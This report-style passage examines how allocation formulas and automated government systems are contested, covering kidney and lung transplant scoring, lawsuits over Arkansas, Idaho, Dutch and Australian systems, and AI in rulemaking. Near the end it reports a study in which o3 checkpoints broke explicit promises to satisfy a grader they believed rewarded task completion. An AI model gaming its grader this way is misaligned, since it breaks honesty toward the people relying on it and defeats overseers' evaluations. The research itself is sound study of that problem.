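American arguments over who should receive a donated kidney or lung have mostly been about how much to value extra years of life against medical urgency, time already spent waiting, or distance from the donor, whereas the dispute over greenhouse gases was mostly about what a statute means. The allocation formulas give each factor a weight, so patients can see the weights and object to a particular number.

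The choice of allocation formula matters a great deal because there are too few organs. About 100,000 people are on the American waiting list at any time, most of them for a kidney, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026).

### Who sets transplant policy

In 1984 Congress provided for a national network to match organs with patients. That network, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), is a private body that works under federal contract. Its members include transplant hospitals and the regional organisations that recover organs from donors. Committees of surgeons, physicians, patients and donor families draft its policies, and a board votes on them. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, oversees the network.

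The Final Rule, the department's regulation for the network, sets several aims for allocation policies, which must rest on sound medical judgment, seek the best use of donated organs, avoid waste and futile transplants, promote patients' access and keep placement efficient. They may consider where a patient lives only as far as the other requirements demand. The rule also requires the network to rank candidates from "most to least medically urgent", as the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) points out, though the network applies this differently to each organ.

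The Final Rule does not rank these aims, so the network has to. The network must also let its members and other interested people comment on proposed policies, under a procedure separate from the APA's notice and comment.

### Ranking patients by life-years

The network originally favoured kidney patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. As anti-rejection drugs improved, matching mattered less, and waiting time became the main criterion without the network quite choosing it. John Friedewald, who chaired the kidney committee, told the board that the system had stopped achieving "any goal other than transplanting the candidate waiting the longest" (Friedewald (2013), in *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*).

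The board ordered a review in 2003 and in 2004 told the reviewers to consider how much longer each patient would live with a transplant. This led to a measure called life years from transplant (LYFT), which compares a patient's expected survival with a given kidney to expected survival on dialysis. In an invented example, a patient expected to live 20 years with the kidney and 8 without it would gain 12 years, and would rank ahead of a patient expected to live 10 years with it and 4 without it, who would gain 6.

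Older people usually have fewer years to gain, so LYFT would have moved many kidneys to younger patients. The network discussed it at a public forum in Dallas in 2007, set it out in a request for information in 2008, and held another forum in St Louis in 2009 with groups including the American Association of Kidney Patients and the National Kidney Foundation. Besides objecting about age, participants complained that the measure was too complicated. A patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and hospitals doubted they could keep everyone on their lists medically ready for surgery.

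The committee ran more than 50 simulations of different policies. Friedewald's presentation to the board compared the main versions by the life-years each would gain annually and by the share of kidneys that would go to people over 50.

| Version | Life-years gained | Share of kidneys to recipients over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
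| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

People aged 50 or older made up more than 60% of the kidney waiting list, according to OPTN's *Kidney Proposal FAQ*. The adopted version was the most favourable to them of the five versions, but it offered only about a third of the life-years projected under LYFT.

### From age matching to a limited role for longevity

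After the St Louis forum, the committee looked for something simpler and considered matching donors and patients by age. In February 2011 it published a plan to give the best 20% of kidneys to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival. The other 80% of kidneys would go first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, as American Medical News' *Kidney transplant plan would give preference to younger patients* (2011) reported.

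In August 2011 the committee received feedback that this plan would violate the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which restricts age discrimination in federally funded programmes. The problem was the hard cutoff, which would give a patient 15 years older than the donor priority over one 16 years older, whatever their health. After consulting legal experts, the committee dropped age matching, according to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012).

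The 2012 proposal kept longevity matching for the best 20% of kidneys and left the rest to a points system based mainly on waiting time. It estimated survival from four facts: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. For someone over 25 who is on dialysis and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, the formula reduces to

score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

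A lower score means longer expected survival. A 40-year-old who has spent five years on dialysis scores about 1.27, just low enough for the top 20%. The score is only moderately accurate. It correctly predicts which of two recipients will live longer about 69% of the time, though a model using every available measurement would be right only about 71% of the time.

Age still has a large effect. In Friedewald's figures, the favoured group includes 97% of candidates aged 18 to 25, 10% of those aged 46 to 55, and nobody older. Critics continued to call this age discrimination. The committee could answer that the score used age, along with other medical facts, to predict survival, and that older patients could still compete for four-fifths of the kidneys. That is a better legal argument than the one for age matching, but it is unlikely to satisfy a healthy 60-year-old who wants one of the best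 kidneys.

The proposal also had other aims. Some patients have antibodies that react to almost every donor. In 2010, the patients who were hardest to match received 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for patients without such antibodies. The new system gave the hardest-to-match patients up to 202 points, compared with one point for each year of waiting. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor put the patient on the list years later. Eight commenters opposed that change, but the committee kept it because limiting the credit would disproportionately harm minority patients.

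The formal comment period ran from September to December 2012. Only 16 comments addressed the survival score, and the committee left it unchanged. Comments changed some details, such as when a patient must give special consent to a lower-quality kidney. The public had its main influence earlier, while the network was still publishing rough concepts. Like the federal agencies Mendelson criticises, the kidney committee settled the important choices before it published its proposal, but it did much of that work in public.

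The board adopted the policy in June 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. Darren Stewart and colleagues compared the year before with the year after and found that transplants between people more than 30 years apart in age fell by 23%. Transplants to the hardest-to-match patients and to people with at least ten years on dialysis rose sharply at first, then tapered off. Kidneys travelled farther and more of them were slow to start working, but the share still functioning after six months did not change significantly.

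### Lawsuits over where patients live

After the kidney reform, the network still offered most organs first to patients in the territory of the organisation that recovered them, so an organ could go to a healthier patient inside the territory before a very sick one outside it. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a young woman waiting for lungs in New York, sued the health department over these territorial boundaries. The department told the network to review its policy, and within days the network began to offer lungs first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital.

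Liver patients brought a similar suit in 2018. The department concluded that using such territories in allocation "has not and cannot be justified" under the Final Rule (quoted in OPTN, 2019). The network replaced the territories for livers in February 2020 and for kidneys in March 2021. Hospitals that expected to lose livers also sued, which delayed the change. Glazier, who runs an organ recovery organisation in New England and supports wider sharing, notes in *Facts from the Frontline* (2025) that no court has overturned the reforms.

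The patients therefore changed the policy without winning a final judgment. They could rely on a specific sentence in the Final Rule about residence, and the government decided it could not defend the old boundaries. People who thought the kidney formula gave too little weight to longevity had nothing as specific to rely on.

### The lung score of 2023

A patient just outside a circle can also lose an organ to a much healthier patient just inside it. The network decided to replace geographic zones with a single score that includes distance as one of several factors. It took comments on the lung version from August to September 2021, and the board considered it that December (OPTN 2021). The lung score came into use on 9 March 2023.

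Each patient receives up to 100 points for a particular pair of lungs. The table compares the original weights with those in force since May 2026 (OPTN, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, 2025).

| Component | What earns points | 2023 weight | 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | A high risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | Longer expected survival over five years | 25 | 23.61 |
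| Candidate biology | Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match harder | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (most of the points) or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 |

To help choose the original weights, the network ran several rounds of an exercise that inferred people's values from the choices they made. Valapour and colleagues report that this produced weights of 15% for biology and 20% for access. The researchers then simulated how different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients, which the committee wanted to see. In the simulations, waiting-list deaths fell by 36% to 47% compared with the previous system, and fell more when efficiency had a lower weight, according to a summary by Physician's Weekly. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Changes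 in Lung Allocation* (2021) describes an online tool that let anyone change the weights and see how the order of patients changed.

The network ran a related exercise for kidneys from January to March 2022. It asked 431 participants to compare pairs of attributes, presented as descriptions of patients, and to judge how much more one should count than the other (OPTN (2022)). The method turns these comparisons into weights. For example, if there were only two attributes and a participant considered one three times as important as the other, the weights would be 75% and 25%. The committee could use the results to help choose simulations, but was not bound by them.

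Early national studies of the lung score found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss in short-term survival, according to the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*. The simulations had missed at least one problem, a fall in transplants for people with blood type O after March 2023, and the network had to raise these patients' points that September. Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution, recounts this in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* and attributes the fall to the loss of an older priority for patients with the donor's exact blood type.

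### The change of weights in 2025

In October 2025 HRSA reported that organ recovery organisations had been offering lungs out of sequence more often, passing over patients at the top of the ranked list. It linked the rise to the 2023 score, which had spread offers over more hospitals and longer distances. The board asked the lung committee for ways to make the list easier to follow.

The committee unanimously preferred to leave the weights alone, because out-of-sequence offers had already fallen to nearly their earlier level. It advised that, if the board insisted on acting, the most responsible option was to raise the weight on placement efficiency to 15%. Its hurried modelling had shown waiting-list deaths rising at higher weights. On 20 November 2025, the day the committee met, the board adopted that option by emergency action, 30 votes to 2 (OPTN (2025)).

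Suppose two invented adults compete for the same lungs. Patient A could expect to live about 87 of the next 365 days without a transplant and is 850 nautical miles from the donor. Patient B could expect about 166 days and is 90 miles away. On a scale from 0 to 1, the published formulas rate their urgency at 0.44 and 0.20, and the new distance scale rates their placement efficiency at 0.40 and 0.90. Let both rate 0.80 for post-transplant outcomes, 0.20 for biology and 0 for access. Multiplying each rating by its weight gives these points:

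| Component | A, 2023 weights | B, 2023 weights | A, 2026 weights | B, 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 11.00 | 5.00 | 10.39 | 4.72 |
| Post-transplant outcomes | 20.00 | 20.00 | 18.89 | 18.89 |
| Candidate biology | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Patient access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency | 4.00 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 13.50 |
| Total | 38.00 | 37.00 | 38.11 | 39.94 |

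Patient A leads under the old weights and Patient B under the new ones, although neither patient's health has changed.

The example holds the distance scale constant to isolate the weights, but the board changed that scale too. Under the complete 2023 formula, the extra distance would have lowered Patient A's score by only about 1.3 points. It now lowers the score by 7.5 points, nearly six times as much. Someone who read only that the weight had gone from 10% to 15% would badly underestimate the change.

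The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, and the public could comment from 20 May to 3 July. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group working with 17 others, reported shortly before the deadline that nearly 350 people had commented through its website. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, strongly opposed the change (ISHLT 2026). It argued that nobody had shown that the weights caused the out-of-sequence offers, and that the network had not completed the modelling that the lung committee requested. Sinha added that the change was not an emergency, since it could wait almost six months.

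The board was reasonably concerned that if recovery organisations bypass the list, the published weights no longer decide who receives the lungs. Some board members also doubted that the recent improvement would last once scrutiny eased. But these concerns are a stronger argument for making organisations follow the list, which the lung committee also wanted, than for giving urgency less weight, especially before the modelling was complete.

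The emergency change expires twelve months after it takes effect unless the board adopts it permanently or replaces it. The board will decide during a wider overhaul, in which HRSA has divided the network's work among several contractors, including the American Institutes for Research, which supports the board. The government is also removing organ recovery organisations it considers unsafe, and in August 2026 it moved to decertify one serving Kentucky and parts of three neighbouring states (Mukherjee (2026), in *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*). Kidneys still have no comparable single score. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* describes the work on one as a project and not yet a proposed policy.

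### Why objections to the kidney formula succeeded

In *Voices in the Code*, Robinson (2022) used interviews and unpublished archives to reconstruct the kidney reform from 2004 to 2014. He presents it as a rare example of a community building a life-and-death algorithm in a relatively inclusive and accountable way, and describes how participants gradually came to understand the problem together. An earlier article on his research, Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), singles out public input and transparency.

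Transparency helped because the network published forecasts of the formula's results as well as the formula itself. Few patients could have worked out from the equations that LYFT would send 29% of kidneys to people over 50, but anyone could object to that figure once they saw it. Unlike the scattered beneficiaries of most public programmes, patients also had national organisations that could attend forums for years.

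The Final Rule also mattered, because its several aims let the committee give up two-thirds of LYFT's projected life-years and still comply. The EPA, by contrast, could not weigh costs in *Whitman*. But a rule with several aims also leaves the network free to refuse requests for change. The lung patients in 2026 had a visible formula, organised groups and the support of the relevant experts, but the board had already acted without them. The kidney patients had the same advantages, and also a committee willing to publish its ideas before committing to any of them.

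The people who took part were also a narrow group. Transplant professionals understood the models and attended as part of their jobs. The 431 participants in the 2022 exercise chose to take part, so their answers may not match those of the wider public or the tens of thousands of people waiting for a kidney. Patients whose doctors never refer them for a transplant are even less likely to be heard. The 2014 policy helped some of them by counting their earlier years on dialysis, but only once they had joined the list.

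The reform also took eleven years, from the board's first request to when the new system took effect. Some of that time went into making the policy fairer, since the early versions would have hurt older patients far more. But people were dying on the waiting list throughout. If the network's forecast was right, patients lost about 8,380 years of life for each year of further discussion.

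## Legal challenges to automated government decisions since 2016

Patients could argue about the kidney formula for years before it affected anyone's place on the list. People have often learned about other automated systems only after officials used them to cut benefits or demand money. Some have sued, and they have won several prominent cases. The judges mostly faulted how officials had built, adopted or explained a system, so the officials could still pursue the same aim with a better system.

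### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays caregivers to help disabled people on low incomes wash, dress and eat at home. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), Chief Justice John Dan Kemp of the state's Supreme Court described a change in how the programme set hours of care. For about seventeen years, nurses had assessed each person and used their professional judgment to set the weekly hours. In 2016 the department began to use a formula that placed each person in one of 23 tiers based on the answers to 286 questions. Each tier had a fixed number of hours, between 6 and 81 a week. A nurse who thought someone belonged in a different tier could not move them.

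Seven recipients sued after their hours fell by an average of 43%. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Louella Jones went from 40 to 19 and testified that she had gone without food and sat in soiled clothing. But the plaintiffs also reported in their brief that hours had risen for 43% of people in the programme and fallen for 47%, so the department had redistributed care as well as cutting it. The plaintiffs argued that the people with the most acute needs had lost the most, which is an objection to how the department weighed recipients' needs against each other.

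The courts ruled on a narrower ground, whether the department had given proper notice of the rule. Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give notice of what a proposed rule will do, or at least of the subjects it covers, and a rule is invalid if the agency has not substantially complied. The department's notice mentioned a merger of two programmes and a higher rate for personal care, but not the formula, and a letter told recipients they would "continue to receive the same services". In February 2017 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs or cutting their hours. Kemp's court upheld that order in November because the plaintiffs would probably win on the defective notice. It did not consider whether the formula allotted enough care.

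In May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the formula at all until it properly adopted a rule. Four days later, according to the State of Arkansas' *Arkansas Administrative Rules*, the department had an emergency rule in place, which it could issue without public notice. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court reversed him 5–2 in April 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Kemp dissented, writing that the department had shown no evidence to justify an emergency.

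By then the department had taken public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule that allowed the same formula. The recipients had won the right to object before the rule was adopted, but the department heard their objections and kept the formula. When Griffen lifted his ban in October 2018, almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue reassessments had piled up. In January 2019 the department switched to another method of awarding hours. Within a few months about 30 people had told Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the plaintiffs, that they had lost their places in the programme.

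### Idaho's budget tool

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, developmentally disabled adults in Idaho persuaded a federal judge that the formula used to set their service budgets was defective. Idaho funds services that let about 3,600 people live at home or in the community instead of an institution. State software set each person's annual budget by starting from a fixed sum and adjusting it for age, living situation and needs. For one woman's 2011–12 budget, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

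The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) examines how officials built this tool. They started with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Many others had unmatched identity numbers or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. Officials estimated that the tool would give 10% to 15% of participants too little, but they never checked how many actually received too little. When the state still let staff reconsider the tool's results, reconsideration raised 62% of budgets.

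Recipients have a property interest in their benefits, so the state must follow due process before reducing them. Judge B. Lynn Winmill weighed what a recipient stood to lose, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. He held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to improve the tool, test it regularly and find every participant a competent helper for appeals. The state also had to let participants use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence, which it had previously refused to do because the publisher feared copying.

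Winmill thought the parties could agree on repairs because "both sides want an accurate budget tool", but whether a budget is accurate depends on what it should pay for. Under Idaho's rules, the programme exists to provide "the greatest degree of independence possible" and enhance people's quality of life. In 2011, however, the legislature required a narrower test for appeals, which let officials raise a budget only to protect the person's "health and safety". Someone who was safe at home but could seldom leave it might fail this test despite having a good claim under the programme's stated purpose. Winmill ordered the state to define "health and safety" in writing but left the test in place.

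A settlement later in 2016 required Idaho to develop a new system. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, says that the state has still not introduced a fair one and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. Idaho also considered a replacement tool whose publisher did not let recipients see the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic" and violates due process.

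### The Dutch fraud-detection system

Challengers to a Dutch system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) did question the government's aim, or at least its urgency. SyRI linked public records, such as those on work, tax, housing and benefits, to find people who might be committing fraud. It gave points for each warning sign and counted a score above a set threshold as a potential hit. Analysts then checked the hits and decided whom to report for investigation. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they considered problem districts.

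Several civil society groups sued, with the support of a trade union federation. They relied on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a state interfere with private life only where "necessary in a democratic society" for certain purposes, such as the country's economic well-being. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) records that both sides accepted fraud prevention as a legitimate purpose, but the groups denied that SyRI met a "pressing social need". They argued that its projects had produced no results, and that the government should check applications more strictly at the start instead of investigating people afterwards.

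The court rejected these arguments. It cited the government's uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. It also said that judges should not decide for themselves how much social value each interest has, and that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

The court nevertheless struck down the legislation behind SyRI on 5 February 2020, because it did not fairly balance fighting fraud against protecting private life. The law did not disclose which facts counted as warning signs, how the model worked or how officials had validated it. Without that information, the court could not tell whether SyRI singled out people because they were poor or had an immigrant background. People the system flagged would also have struggled to defend themselves, because the authorities did not notify them. The court turned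 away two writers who had joined the suit, because they could not show that SyRI had processed their data. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued.

This ruling comes closer than the American ones to reviewing how an agency weighs competing purposes, because a court has to compare those purposes to find a "fair balance". But the court ruled against the legislation because of secrecy about the model. It objected to the legislation "in its current form", so the Dutch parliament could pursue the same aim through a law that disclosed more about the model or provided other safeguards.

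### Robodebt in court

After the ombudsman's 2017 inquiry left Australia's Robodebt scheme in place, Katherine Prygodicz and five others brought a class action over debts that the government had based on averaged income. Under a settlement that the Federal Court approved in June 2021, the government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, and to stop pursuing the invalid debts. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, it also consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* explains that the declarations covered debts based solely on averaged tax data.

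Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, called the Robodebt scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people (Jenkins 2021, *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds*).

The Royal Commission of 2023 uncovered new evidence, and the applicants' lawyers appealed against their own settlement in September 2024. The parties then agreed on a further A$548.5 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The court's ruling on that agreement, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes a "fiasco in public administration" and lists misfeasance in public office among the issues. An official commits this wrong by, for example, harming people through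 an unlawful act while knowing that it is unlawful or being recklessly indifferent to whether it is.

Courts inquire further into officials' minds in a misfeasance claim than in most judicial review, because the claim concerns what the officials knew. But the issue here was what they knew about the scheme's legality. The case established that the government had no authority to treat an average as proof of a debt. The government may still recover actual overpayments.

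### A ruling that did reach an aim

In all four disputes, the challengers won on procedure, error, secrecy or lack of authority, without overturning the government's aim. But four prominent cases are a small sample, and lawyers choose the arguments they expect to win. In Arkansas and Idaho, they also had no reason to attack the purpose of programmes that their clients wanted to keep. SyRI is the only one of the four cases in which the challengers directly disputed how pressing the government's aim was, and they lost on that point.

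The best counterexample is a dispute over American humanities grants, which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, helped cancel on a large scale in 2025. The American Historical Association and other groups sued. In March 2026 they asked for judgment on constitutional grounds, including equal protection, and relied on depositions and records detailing the role of DOGE's staff, according to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026). DOGE staff had described using ChatGPT and keywords associated with diversity, equity and inclusion to make cuts. In May a judge held the cancellations unlawful and found that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

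In that ruling, the judge condemned what officials were selecting for, so a more accurate chatbot would not have fixed the problem. But the judge did not have to rank one lawful aim above another, because the Constitution restricts the use of those characteristics whatever an agency's aim. The plaintiffs could also question the people who had chosen the keywords. If DOGE's staff had merely asked for grants of low value, and the chatbot had picked out the same ones, the plaintiffs would have had a much harder time proving why those grants were chosen.

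### AI in federal rulemaking

The systems in Arkansas and Idaho applied a policy to one person at a time. In 2025 and 2026, federal agencies also began using AI to write or repeal the rules themselves. One tool, SweetREX, was created by an economics undergraduate and runs mainly on Google's Gemini model. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*, DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. DOGE also reportedly used it to write all the deregulatory rules at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Officials presumed that its recommendations were correct, and staff who disagreed had to justify their objections in writing.

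The administration aimed to eliminate half of all federal rules within a year of President Trump's inauguration. People had chosen that aim, and SweetREX was a means to it. A target for the number of repeals is not a reason to repeal any particular rule, and an agency still needs a reason that its own statute allows. *State Farm* required the road safety agency to explain why it was withdrawing a rule. Requiring written reasons only from staff who want to keep a rule reverses that burden.

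That agency's parent, the Department of Transportation, plans to draft rules with Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, has said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we don't even need a very good rule". His remarks appear in *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

Agencies are also using AI to sort public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to classify each commenter as for, against or neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses an AI agent to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

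Sorting comments into "supports" and "opposes" could help staff navigate thousands of letters, but it is a poor substitute for reading them, because an agency has a legal duty to answer significant arguments. A commenter who supports a vaccine rule's purpose but thinks it gives too little weight to rural clinics does not fit neatly under either label. Staff who see only the label will miss the objection to how the agency has ranked its aims.

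Congress ordered federal agencies in 2022 to compile an inventory of their AI uses, which lists 3,611. People can learn from it that a tool exists, but they would need much more information to find out how the tool influenced a rule. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network sued to make the Education Department disclose how much it uses AI in rulemaking. The group suspects that the department used AI to review and answer comments.

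### When an agency cannot state its real reasons

The Center for Progressive Reform bases its legal argument on the *State Farm* rule that an agency may not rely on factors Congress did not intend it to consider. Nobody can yet fully explain why a language model recommended one repeal and not another. If the model relied on an improper factor, an agency that adopts its recommendation has relied on that factor too, without knowing it.

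This argument proves less than it seems to, because officials also have undisclosed motives, and judges normally assess an agency's published explanation rather than its staff's thinking. An official who checks a Gemini draft against the evidence and adopts its reasoning is in much the same position as one who signs a junior colleague's draft. If the published reasons are sound, a court may well uphold the rule.

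The risk is much greater when nobody has done that checking. If an official accepts a model's recommendation by default and then asks the model for a justification, the published reason played no part in the decision. Commerce Secretary Ross gave a contrived explanation that failed in the census case, but he knew why he wanted the citizenship question. An agency that let a model decide might have no reason of its own to disclose, even if it wanted to be honest. Skerry also cites the group Governing for Impact's argument that the APA plausibly requires substantive human involvement, which would stop agencies from handing the whole task to AI.

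Courts have not yet decided whether a rule drafted by AI would survive a legal challenge. The answer was unknown for rules drafted by Gemini when Skerry wrote in May 2026, and in August former officials warned only that judges might overturn such rules. The humanities ruling came closest to settling the question, but it concerned grants rather than a rule, and the judge could identify an unlawful ground from what people had done.

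### Albania's AI minister

Albania went further than the United States, at least in name, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as its minister for public procurement in September 2025. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant that helped people get documents on the government's website. Rama promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption, but the government gave little detail about how Diella would choose between bids or which officials would supervise it.

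The appointment changed less in law than the title suggests, because the presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. A human therefore still answers for what it does. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and said they would take it to the Constitutional Court. Their challenge concerns whether software can hold a minister's office. A company that lost a tender would have a different complaint, perhaps that the system gave too much weight to price and too little to quality, and would presumably have to bring it against the public body that awarded the contract.

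## How the tools would apply to AI administrators

Suppose a company loses a tender that Diella decided and suspects that the system gave price too much weight. The company would first have to find out where that weight came from. If a human official had decided, it would look at the statute and the official's reasons. An AI administrator, meaning an AI system that makes or applies public decisions that officials now make, can get its aim from more sources, which may contradict each other.

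### Where an AI administrator's aim comes from

The purpose of an AI system in an agency, like that of the agency's staff, comes from the enabling statute. Developers turn that purpose into an objective for the system to pursue, which may be a long specification in ordinary language or a short formula that adds up errors. Training then produces the system's actual behaviour, which can differ from both the objective and the statutory purpose.

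OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes a written specification called the Model Spec. Its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

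Such a document gives an objector something definite to dispute. OpenAI dates each version and lists the changes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found, among other changes, that OpenAI had moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Few agencies disclose a change in their priorities so exactly. But Mowshowitz also points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in hard cases. The six unranked principles in the universal-service statute have the same weakness.

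OpenAI can also amend the document when it likes. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people and changed the Model Spec in response to some of their disagreements with it. OpenAI did this voluntarily, because the APA's rules on petitions and comments bind agencies, not private companies. An agency that builds a benefits system on a company's model would therefore probably take on some aims that citizens have no formal way to contest.

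The written aim may also differ from the one a model learns in training. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the October version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested one way the two can differ. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from behaviour alone which of these the model has learned.

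The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders preferred finishing the task. Each copy was then given a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

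The experiment does not show that a benefits system sold today would behave this way, because companies normally add safety training before they release a model. But an agency could not rule out this behavior by reading the system's specification or checking its training scores.

### A benefits system with two settings

A hypothetical benefits system shows what an objector would be disputing. The statute requires an agency to support people who are unable to work and to protect public money from improper payments. The agency's AI system has two settings. Each year, setting A would produce 2,000 wrongful denials and 6,000 wrongful payments, and setting B would produce 5,000 wrongful denials and 2,500 wrongful payments.

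To choose between them, the agency has to decide how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful denial. Call that number *w*. The cost of each setting is then

cost of A = 2,000*w* + 6,000

cost of B = 5,000*w* + 2,500

| Weight on a denial (*w*) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 7,500 | B |
| About 1.17 | 8,333 | 8,333 | Equal |
| 3 | 12,000 | 17,500 | A |

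The better choice changes from B to A where 3,000*w* equals 3,500, at a weight of about 1.17. Someone who thinks a wrongful denial is 10% worse than a wrongful payment should choose B, and someone who thinks it is 20% worse should choose A. Both can accept the statute's two purposes and agree on what they mean, but they disagree about how much each one counts.

The weight is easy to mistake for a technical detail. Suppose the system estimates the probability *p* that a claimant is eligible. Refusing the claim has an expected loss of *p* × *w*, and paying it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the system should pay whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *w*). An engineer who sets the cutoff at 0.5 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the two errors are equally bad. With a weight of 3, the cutoff would be 0.25.

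If the agency instead gives a language model a written instruction to pay eligible people and guard against fraud, there may be no weight to find. Officials could still estimate a weight from the system's errors. If the system behaved like setting A when it could also have behaved like setting B, it would be treating a wrongful denial as at least 1.17 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

### Does automation make an agency's aims clearer?

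In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that machine-learning systems could meet the requirement of an intelligible principle and fit within existing administrative law. Someone must specify in mathematical terms what such a system should maximise or minimise, so officials who use one must define its objective more precisely than most statutes do.

The benefits example partly supports Coglianese and Lehr. A caseworker could decide claims for a whole career without saying how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful denial, but the agency needs a number to calculate which setting is better. That number doesn't help an objector if the agency keeps it secret. The argument also fits language models less well, because officials can direct them in vague prose and the o3 experiment suggests that a model may not acquire the objective stated for it. Engstrom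 and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, add that Coglianese and Lehr mostly discussed potential uses of machine learning rather than tools agencies already had.

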